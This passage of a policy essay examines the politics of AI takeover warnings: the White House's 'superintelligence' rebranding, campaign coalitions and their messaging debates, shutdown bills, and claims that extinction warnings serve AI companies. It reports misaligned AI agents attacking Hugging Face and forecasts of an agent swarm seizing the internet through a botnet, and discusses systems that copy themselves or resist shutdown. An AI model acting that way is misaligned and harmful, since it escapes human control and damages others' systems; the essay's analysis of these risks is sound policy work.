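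The change is closest to substitution, because the White House kept the term "superintelligence" from the warnings but used it to promote the technology's "limitless opportunities", as the order puts it. Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times article describes the new name as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI amid anger over electricity prices and jobs. None of this shows that the White House chose the term to weaken warnings about superintelligence, though it could still have that effect.

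A president widened the term by order and a later president could reverse that, so this differs from concept creep in Haslam's sense. Whether the new sense lasts will depend on people the order does not bind, and Trump has put pressure on them too. Arnold & Porter report that on 8 October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", though he named no penalty. On 27 October he promised to ban the old term from "all relevant documents, and everything else", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). A month later he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted his post in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026).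 A presidential post is not a rule, and the order places no duty on private companies or the press.

The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities of the latest systems, but did not require him to publish it. A definition limited to systems that outperform people would bring official usage closer to researchers' usage. But only Congress can change the statute. A narrower definition could also exempt ordinary AI products from laws that now cover them.

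### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the Accord, Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump told the group to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans.

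Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He was describing the danger of losing the competition between countries, whereas in the takeover warnings that competition is one cause of the danger, because it tempts developers to deploy systems they cannot control. Trump had made a similar point to Clayton's when he presented the Accord, saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins".

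These statements fit securitisation theory because they present the nation as under threat, but they do not include the request for exceptional powers that the theory also predicts. The Accord is voluntary, and the task force is to consider what the government can do with its existing authority, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

The same article, citing Reuters, says the Force will examine how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents involving AI, which is the part of its work most relevant to loss of control. The Force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in early February 2027, 120 days after the announcement. If it recommends that companies report every AI system that escapes their control, even if nobody is injured, the federal government will have gone further than California did in SB 53.

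## Campaign coalitions and the dispute over softening the message

Unlike legislators, who need a majority, campaigners can choose their allies and write the text they ask those allies to sign. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 call for a pause, has published three such texts in three years, each with a more varied group of supporters than the last. People who fear an AI takeover have been arguing about whether to play down that fear to win more support.

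### Three texts from one institute

The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It presented the danger as four questions, about machines that spread propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of our civilisation. At most two of these concern takeover. The letter does not use the word "extinction", although its notes cite Carlsmith's paper on power-seeking AI next to a well-known critique of the present harms of language models.

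The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The institute gave its reasons in a separate introduction, which lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to "even potential human extinction". People who signed the statement endorsed the ban, but not necessarily any of those reasons.

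*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, released on 4 March 2026, sorts 33 principles into five themes: human control over AI, concentrated power, family life and childhood, personal freedom, and companies' responsibility for harm. (The news agency AFP counted 34 in TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.) The third principle repeats the 2025 ban almost word for word.

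| | Pause letter (2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Pro-Human declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | About 31,800 people, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak | More than 134,000 people, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry | Unions, religious groups, parents' groups and AI safety groups; individuals include Bannon, Bengio and Ralph Nader |
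| Threats named | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | None in the sentence itself; the introduction lists several, including extinction | Replacement of people at work and at home, concentrated power, harm to children, loss of control |
| Remedy | A pause of at least six months, then audits and regulation | A ban until two conditions are met | The same ban, with 32 other principles |
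| Place of takeover | One or two of four questions | The ban addresses it directly | About six of 33 principles |

The six principles in the last column call for human control in general, the power to override AI systems, the ban, an off-switch, independent oversight of highly autonomous systems, and a prohibition on systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown. A seventh, against irreversibly limiting humanity's future options, arguably belongs with them.

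The institute proposed stricter remedies for takeover as its group of signatories widened. It asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and an indefinite ban in 2025, and it kept calling for the ban after the churches and unions joined. But it gave less and less of the reason for these measures. None of the three texts explains why an AI system would seek power, and the declaration does not mention extinction. Even the 2023 letter was not purely a takeover warning, since it raised propaganda and lost jobs first.

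This coalition kept its demands as groups joined, unlike the invented one described earlier, partly because its signatories agree only with "the spirit of" the principles. A union that signed has therefore not necessarily asked for a ban on superintelligence. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, signed while noting that some of the provisions on liability needed elaboration. The January meeting in New Orleans, where the coalition settled the text, provides better evidence of agreement. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that 94 per cent of those present approved even the least popular position in the declaration, so at least that share must have approved the ban, although the organisers had chosen whom to invite.

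The signatories still explain the text in different ways, as Eisenberg's idea of strategic ambiguity would predict. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who describes a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, talks about harm to children, lost jobs and power in the hands of a few billionaires "and their machines". Max Tegmark, its chair, told AFP that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". That is true of superintelligence as researchers define it, but it turns a warning about losing power into one about losing work. This change came from Tegmark himself, who has warned about loss of control for years, and not from a journalist.

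The institute talked about jobs and children, but its own polling suggests that a message about control can also be popular. In its *New Poll* (2026) of 1,004 likely American voters, 83 per cent agreed that powerful AI systems must have an off-switch, and 69 per cent supported the ban on superintelligence. The principle that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI, which the press release ranked as the second most popular, had 77 per cent support. All of these figures come from questions written by the institute, which is itself a campaigner.

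The declaration is easy to confuse with the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 organisations, but signing it does not make an organisation a member of the coalition. Aguirre co-founded the coalition, and the Future of Life Institute is on its steering committee. The coalition's ongoing work includes designing safer AI systems and developing campaigns with messages "proven to move people from concern to action".

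### Churches, conservatives and online creators

Participants told Nguyen that Tegmark had invited them to New Orleans. About 90 people came, and they did not know who else would be there until they entered the room. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives. Nobody from the AI industry received an invitation, although Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both endorsed the institute's principles for AI research in 2017. Emilia Javorsky, who runs one of the institute's programmes, said the exclusion was deliberate because company interests had come to dominate other meetings she had attended.

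Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped to draft the declaration. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only so much pressure on lawmakers over child safety, but that lawmakers would have more to fear from several unions acting with religious organisations and some conservatives. The declaration contains something for each of these groups. For instance, it includes faith communities among the relationships that AI should not replace, and defends religious practice alongside free speech.

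The institute also budgeted up to $8 million for an advertising campaign aimed at voters, "Protect What's Human", which began in five states, including Iowa and Michigan. In Florida it agreed to help Governor Ron DeSantis's administration train crisis counsellors and set up a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Snow and his colleagues would call this frame extension, since the institute was founded to prevent "extreme large-scale risks" and was now working on the distress that chatbots can cause.

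Other groups are trying to reach people through online creators. Akshyae Singh co-founded The Frame, a training programme for people who make content about AI safety. He said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that most people outside Silicon Valley and Washington respond to the movement with "Who are you guys?" In an April article about "doomer influencers", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, had found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. The foundation and Doom Debates, an online show, had also signed the declaration. Creators who depend on views have much the same reason as newspapers to choose the most dramatic version of a warning, or to move on to something their audience cares about more.

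AFP reported that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. Tegmark replied that AI offers "incredible opportunities" and that the declaration describes a better way to develop it. His reply addresses the charge of hostility to technology but not the point about China, for which he would need to explain how a ban could bind both countries.

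Humans First, a campaign group that signed the declaration, has drawn more personal criticism. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church for people from the left and right. Half an hour after the meeting began, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the group "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan attack from the right, claims that two people who worked at the Center for AI Safety had incorporated the group without advertising the connection. It calls the group a fake grassroots movement built by effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement paid for much of the early research on AI safety.

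The organisers told the audience in New York that Humans First was nonpartisan, according to Spitfire News, which criticised the group's ties to Donald Trump's supporters. But the Washington Examiner reported that, exactly a month after the meeting, the group rebranded itself as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" in favour of an "America First AI policy". Joe Allen, a senior fellow at Humans First, had told Nguyen that people can inspire a pro-human movement but cannot engineer one.

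The supporters' worries can be sincere whoever founded the movement. NBC News met neighbours at the church who were anxious about electricity prices, and engineers who wondered what AI would do to human creativity. But people asked to join a movement could reasonably want to know who founded it and what the founders fear most. If The Dossier's account is right, the organisers could simply have told them.

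### The case for a wider message

Advocates of a wider message point first to the movement's small size. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, at a time when anxiety about jobs and surveillance was common. It suggests that safety advocates should give up enough control of their story to draw on this discontent.

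*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two campaigns. PauseAI, which wants to stop the development of more powerful AI, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and ended a plan for a data centre. Signing a petition takes less effort than attending a march, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks. The Statement on Superintelligence has more than 70 times as many signatures as the petition. The Pennsylvania campaign did succeed, but it only needed local officials to reject one building, and they have no power to ban superintelligence.

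A second argument is that people can slow the race without sharing the fear of a takeover. According to the same post, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned data centres in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The protesters objected to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. A company that needs a data centre to train a model has to wait, whatever the protesters' reasons. But it may build somewhere else, so the value of the stalled projects does not measure how much the protests have slowed AI development.

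Others hope that new supporters will come to share the larger concern later. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for Humans First, told Transformer that people talk about jobs and other problems because they feel them now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. The forum post cites a British precedent. After the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, journalists wrote first about children and bad content, then about how companies designed their platforms. Parliament eventually passed an Online Safety Act that went far beyond the original case.

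The British example shows that a law can expand beyond the harm that inspired it. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because all the harms that law covers come from services people already use, and campaigners could point to victims. Someone who wants chatbots kept away from children has to accept several further claims before fearing that an AI system will seize power. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* suggests another model, the climate movement, which linked immediate harms such as traffic pollution with long-term warming. Vehicle exhaust causes both, so cutting it helps with both, whereas labelling AI-generated pictures does nothing to stop a misaligned system.

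In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. Transformer also uses the attack to argue for building a coalition, suggesting that such violence may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm without first giving frightened people a political outlet. PauseAI, on whose forum the man had reportedly posted, condemned the attack. One alleged crime is very little evidence about how a movement should speak. Besides, many of those who cheered the attack online seem to have been angry about wealth and power, and a broad coalition would presumably appeal to that anger too.

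Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, draws the opposite conclusion from some of the same facts. He argues that a mass movement has to make very simple claims that fit grievances people already hold, such as hostility to technology companies or fear of inequality, and that sophisticated policy ideas would not survive this. His objection applies to blunt campaigners as well as those who soften their message. He cites the title of Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as an early sign of the simplification he expects.

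### When leaving something out is dishonest

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour made the moral case against softening in 2023, in *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*. They had spoken to many people, including politicians and AI safety researchers, and kept hearing the same reasoning:

1. It would be best to stop progress towards AGI, but that is infeasible.
2. I should therefore argue for something feasible, even if it is not ideal.
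3. If I admit what I really want, people will take me less seriously about the feasible proposal.
4. I will therefore choose my words tactically, without saying anything false.

Leahy and Alfour reply that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the speaker intends. They also say this habit causes the political difficulty it is meant to avoid. Each person who keeps quiet makes those who speak look more extreme, which gives the next person another reason to keep quiet. Kuran and Sunstein's reputational cascade works the same way.

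Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Leahy and Alfour said that some researchers praised these policies loudly while privately believing that a saner world would stop. Dario Amodei of Anthropic could then present a moratorium as extreme.

A reader of Leahy and Alfour's post objected that advocating a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as they do not hide their preference for $20. The reader also thought "lying" was the wrong word for an omission. Leahy and Alfour would have a good answer to the second point, since an omission can mislead a listener as much as a lie can. But the minimum-wage example means they also have to show that an advocate concealed the first choice,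 which they cannot do from the wording of a compromise.

The Future of Life Institute mostly passes this test. Its declaration does not mention extinction, but readers can learn what the institute fears from its website, which promotes a study in which Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". The declaration's signatories include PauseAI, ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and Malo Bourgon, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some of the strongest advocates of plain speech evidently saw no dishonesty in it either.

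Soares applies a similar standard in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), asking whether speakers have plainly named the problem they consider most important. Someone who thinks superintelligence is an urgent danger but tells an official only that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons fails this test. A speaker can pass it and still be polite by explaining the main worry, accepting that the official may disagree, and offering to work together where their interests overlap.

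A mild statement may also accurately reflect what the speaker believes. In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant put the danger closer to 25 per cent than 90. At those odds, the participant said, a coalition to stop AI might make many possible futures much worse, so they could not honestly call for a stop without adding conditions. Someone with that view might mislead people by using Soares's preferred phrase, that nobody should race towards superintelligence.

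### What persuades lawmakers

Soares believes plain speech also works better. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to say what they really feared. The boldest fear they voiced was that future AI might help Iran build a nuclear weapon. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that might begin within three years. Soares does not name the official, so readers cannot check the story.

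Soares also counts endorsements of his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. That is an impressive result, but Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. People who praise the book also would not necessarily vote for a ban.

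The clearest disagreement concerns SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand regulation strong enough to prevent it. The final bill did not state the extinction threat, and he believes politicians therefore saw it as an attempt to burden an ordinary young industry. He quotes Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who said that regulation would weaken America against China or protect established companies. Soares thinks the modest remedy made the warning less believable, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual safety reports.

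That summary is somewhat unfair to the bill, which also required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The quotations are also weak evidence, because both men were talking about AI regulation in general and might have made the same complaint about a bill that repeatedly mentioned extinction.

A friend of Soares who helped write SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been weaker. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations. The friend later said the endorsements for the book were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people could say in Washington, but was still unsure that a blunter bill would have done better, since plain speech that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

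Another participant, who also knew people who had worked on the bill, asked who would have changed sides if it had been stronger, and said the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it certainly would not have. This person thought opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI systems had improved. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, aimed openly at extinction, rather than the same bill with more restrictions. He recalled expecting that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good to the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might have affected his memory. By that account, he and his friend were partly judging the bill by different aims.

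California has since provided some evidence for the friend's view. SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement, became law in 2025, a year after a stronger bill failed. This one comparison doesn't settle the matter, because public opinion may have changed during that year.

Campaigners have also tried recruiting people through other concerns, with discouraging results. One person who spent about a year at PauseAI's international organisation had expected these recruits to accept the extinction argument eventually, much as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to care about animals. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The campaigner now thinks the group should put extinction at the front of everything it does.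 For example, when PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken promises made at the Seoul summit, its signs and speeches explained that this mattered because of the risk of extinction.

This experience counts against the idea that other issues bring in recruits easily. It provides little evidence about whether such recruits later change their minds, because hardly any arrived. The artists may also have ignored PauseAI because they did not know it. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, spent months talking to Weingarten before her union signed.

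The largest body of evidence for plain speech comes from ControlAI. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the Lords, and the rest in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, she writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She had doubled the number of meetings by the time she wrote *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

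ControlAI says it describes the extinction risk "without mincing words". In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, founder Andrea Miotti says the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in just over a year and that more than 110 British lawmakers joined its campaign. He also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI has since briefed more than 100 members of the US Congress and their staff.

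These results make it hard to argue that politicians automatically dismiss anyone who mentions extinction. They do not show that bluntness worked better than the alternatives, mainly because there is no comparison group. ControlAI also reports its own results, and the lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who refused. Dividing 110 by 200 would not give a success rate, because the 200 may not all be British and some supporters may have signed without a briefing. A better test would randomly assign willing lawmakers to a briefing about extinction or one about misuse, then record who signed something and what they said in Parliament a year later.

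ControlAI's own campaign also rewords its warning to some extent. Its British supporters recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, which is a term government ministries use. García Martínez and her colleagues explain the fear of extinction when they meet lawmakers, who then endorse the warning in terms their fellow lawmakers will find familiar. This differs from the practice Leahy and Alfour condemn, because the lawmakers have heard the full claim before signing the milder one.

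Plain warnings can also backfire, because readers who accept that superintelligence would be immensely powerful may conclude that they should build it first. Transformer reports that early AI safety researchers avoided publicity partly because they feared starting a race to superintelligence, and that Bostrom's bestselling book on its dangers helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI.

### What the resulting policies would do about takeover

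An honest and persuasive campaign can still lead to a policy that does not reduce the danger of takeover. A government could adopt 26 of the declaration's 33 principles, including liability for defects, labels on AI-generated content and a ban on legal personhood for machines, without restricting a system that copies itself or resists shutdown. The declaration's supporters in Florida focused their early work on similar measures. Besides the institute's training for counsellors, Humans First campaigned for a state bill that would bar children from having accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's consent. Such a law might well protect children, but it would not affect how a company trains its most powerful model.

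Other proposals are closer to the original warning. In Britain, 11 members of Parliament from three parties sponsored an amendment in March 2026 that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in a catastrophic emergency. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes it as the first proposed British law to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security. Two of the sponsors, John McDonnell of Labour and the Conservative Desmond Swayne, had signed ControlAI's statement. Sponsoring the amendment is a better sign of ControlAI's influence than signing the statement, though they might have done so without its outreach.

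U.S. House members from both parties have introduced a similar bill. Regulators could respond to a dangerous model in steps, from slowing it down or limiting access to ordering a complete shutdown, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the evidence. ControlAI supports the bill, as does the Alliance for Secure AI, another signatory of the declaration.

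Both measures would help early in the takeover scenario, when people have noticed a problem and can still act. They would help less if a system had hidden its actions or copied itself to machines abroad, because the legal authority to order a shutdown doesn't provide the technical means to carry it out. The ban on superintelligence in the institute's last two texts would apply earlier, before anyone built the system. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders plans to propose such a ban, along with a broader pause. The ban's success would depend on whether regulators could identify superintelligence before it existed and whether other countries agreed to the ban.

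How bluntly a text describes the danger is a poor guide to how strong a remedy it proposes. Brad Sherman's announcement compares humans with the Neanderthals, but his bill would mainly fund research. The Statement on Superintelligence mentions extinction only in its introduction, yet it demands a prohibition. Soares, who helped Sherman with the bill, would presumably want both frank language and a prohibition. Campaigners who can get only one have to decide whether they are trying to change lawmakers' beliefs or restrict what companies may build.

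## The claim that extinction warnings serve the AI companies

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and continued to develop the technology. Critics have drawn three conclusions from this: the warnings advertise the companies' products, they draw attention away from the harm AI does now, and they justify rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Evidence for one of these conclusions often does not support the others.

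It also matters whether the accusation is about where the warning came from, why people repeat it or how they use it. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that the warnings help to justify the companies' valuations and draw attention from present harms. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". But he traces the idea to John von Neumann in the 1950s and I. J. Good in the 1960s, before any of these companies existed, so the companies did not invent the warning, though they may still profit from it. A chief executive can also sincerely believe a warning that raises the value of his company.

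Most of the evidence in this dispute shows that companies benefited, which is easier to establish than that the warnings were the reason.

| Accusation | Shows only a benefit | Would show that warnings caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Investment rises while executives issue warnings | Investors value a company more highly after reading its warnings than after reading only its promises |
| Distraction | Governments write rules for future systems while present harms continue | Drafts and minutes show officials dropping a rule on present harms because of the extinction argument |
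| Burden on rivals | A safety rule costs small companies proportionately more | Records show legislators choosing that rule over an equally safe, cheaper one because of the warnings |

### Warnings as advertising

O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence justifies enormous valuations for companies with no steady profits. If a company is building humanity's last invention, investors may stop applying the usual tests. Quartz made a milder version of this argument about a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times, and Quartz wrote that his warning "also reads as a positioning statement".

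Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, points to SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. Much of its pitch rested on the claim that the industry is close to building AGI or superintelligence. But SpaceX was promising power, not warning of extinction, and companies can promise power without frightening anyone, for instance by promising cures for most major diseases, as Amodei (2026) does in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

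Investment did grow along with the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues cite an estimate that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that the warnings caused the increase, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and alarmed people.

Fear can also put customers off. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a leading opponent of AI regulation, says the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. The advertising argument is stronger when it is limited to companies that warn about AI in general and present themselves as the careful supplier, as O'Sullivan says Anthropic does. Either this strategy or real concern would explain why a company with a reputation for caution issues so many warnings.

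Maréchal thinks the executives are sincere. She draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In her view, powerful people in the industry believe that superhuman machines are coming and that people may merge with them, and they are spending trillions of dollars because of that belief. Proving that the executives are sincere would therefore rebut the charge that their warnings are cynical marketing, but it would strengthen Maréchal's complaint.

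### Warnings as distraction

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has published two versions of the distraction argument. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophe, which makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small.

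His main example is the European Commission. A 2021 Commission document did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months after that, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

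The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker law for other reasons, such as fear of falling behind the United States. Kayser-Bril says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the 2023 statement, but they signed it at the Center for AI Safety's invitation. He finds it suspicious that no executive who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it. This is a fair point about Elon Musk, who signed the call and started an AI company the same year, but it does not apply to Amodei, who writes that a pause "made little sense back then". Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks executives more probably noticed how well the message worked.

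Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make an argument that doesn't assume a conspiracy. They take long-term risks seriously, but say that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. This leaves out the cases in between, where a misaligned system can cost a company a great deal of money without causing extinction. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, but OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to a Fortune newsletter reposted under the title *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026).

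Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from press articles. According to the argument, the warnings increase hype and investment, let executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for the future. For each of these four effects, they ask whether it exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Executives were influential in other industries long before anyone worried about AI, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same period that he vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

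This shows that the critics have not proved their case, but they may still be right. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, since money spent removing bias from training data may do little to prevent extinction. As evidence against distraction in legislation, they cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covers bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan cites the same order for the opposite conclusion, because it placed its strongest duties on the developers of very large models. Both descriptions can be true, since the order addressed present harms but with weaker requirements. That supports a modest version of the distraction claim, about enforcement rather than attention, though it doesn't show that the warnings were responsible.

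### Amodei's essay and the charge of a cartel

The third accusation became prominent after 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed what misaligned agents could do. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to slow down in three steps. First, they would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Next, they would agree on common standards and limits with other companies in democratic countries. Third, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

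Sacks replied the next day, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Amodei and Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their two companies were the frontier. He said they should stop pretending they needed permission, an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", or an approval process that replaced product liability. He argued that if they insisted on their own rules first, they would prove they wanted regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators.

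In *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (Townhall, 2026), the commentator Erick Erickson explains how safety rules could help a large company. An audit costs about the same for any company, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. If an audit cost $20 million a year, Anthropic, which the Fortune newsletter put on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, would spend about 0.03 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 per cent.

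A rule's effect on competition depends on which companies it covers. A rule for only the largest developers would cost a start-up nothing. Coverage also matters for a limit on the speed of development. Erickson says the best open models, whose files anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a law halved everyone's pace, a developer four months behind would need eight months to reach the leaders' present level, but if it slowed only the leaders, the gap would shrink. Amodei wants regulation that "targets all US frontier AI companies", according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Such regulation would leave most start-ups free to catch up.

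The charge is stronger for open models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that in July 2026 Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought to ban open models, but called for mandatory safety tests of every model before release. He also said that developers find it hard to put guardrails on open models or to monitor their use. A test that required permanent guardrails would therefore exclude most open models without banning them by name. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) similarly complains in his headline that the company wants to ban everything that makes such models good.

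*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the big American companies are issuing warnings just as cheaper Chinese open models erode their lead. The timing may explain some of the urgency, but it can't explain where Amodei's position came from, because he had already asked the Senate for testing and auditing in 2023.

Sacks's test of sincerity is flawed, because a company that truly feared its own models might still refuse to slow down alone. A rival could take its customers and build the same thing a few months later. Both a sincere company and a scheming one would ask for rules that bind everyone. Sacks also suggested that the two companies "agree not to build" superintelligence. But Erickson observes that competitors who discuss how fast each will move risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Amodei asked for government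 involvement partly to address that problem.

Critics on the left raised different objections. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He added in his newsletter, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejected the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors have the threat of serious government penalties behind them. That is a good objection to the voluntary first step, but a weaker one to the whole plan, since Amodei also wants a law.

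### How the essay changed in the retelling

According to Erickson, Amodei wrote that it would be "helpful" for the government "to mediate or at least enable these discussions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) described this as a request for an antitrust waiver, while Sacks called it a demand to suspend the law. Sacks's description is exaggerated, but Miller's is reasonable because Amodei also says that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

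The American Conservative also exaggerated the danger, writing that Amodei "seems to think the product he is building will destroy the world". The essay's most specific forecast is a botnet that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

Other outlets made the evidence sound harmless. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the attack on Hugging Face as an agent misbehaving in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment". Both writers may have misunderstood Amodei's own label, "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", which does not make clear that Hugging Face was the victim.

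### What the companies asked for and what they did

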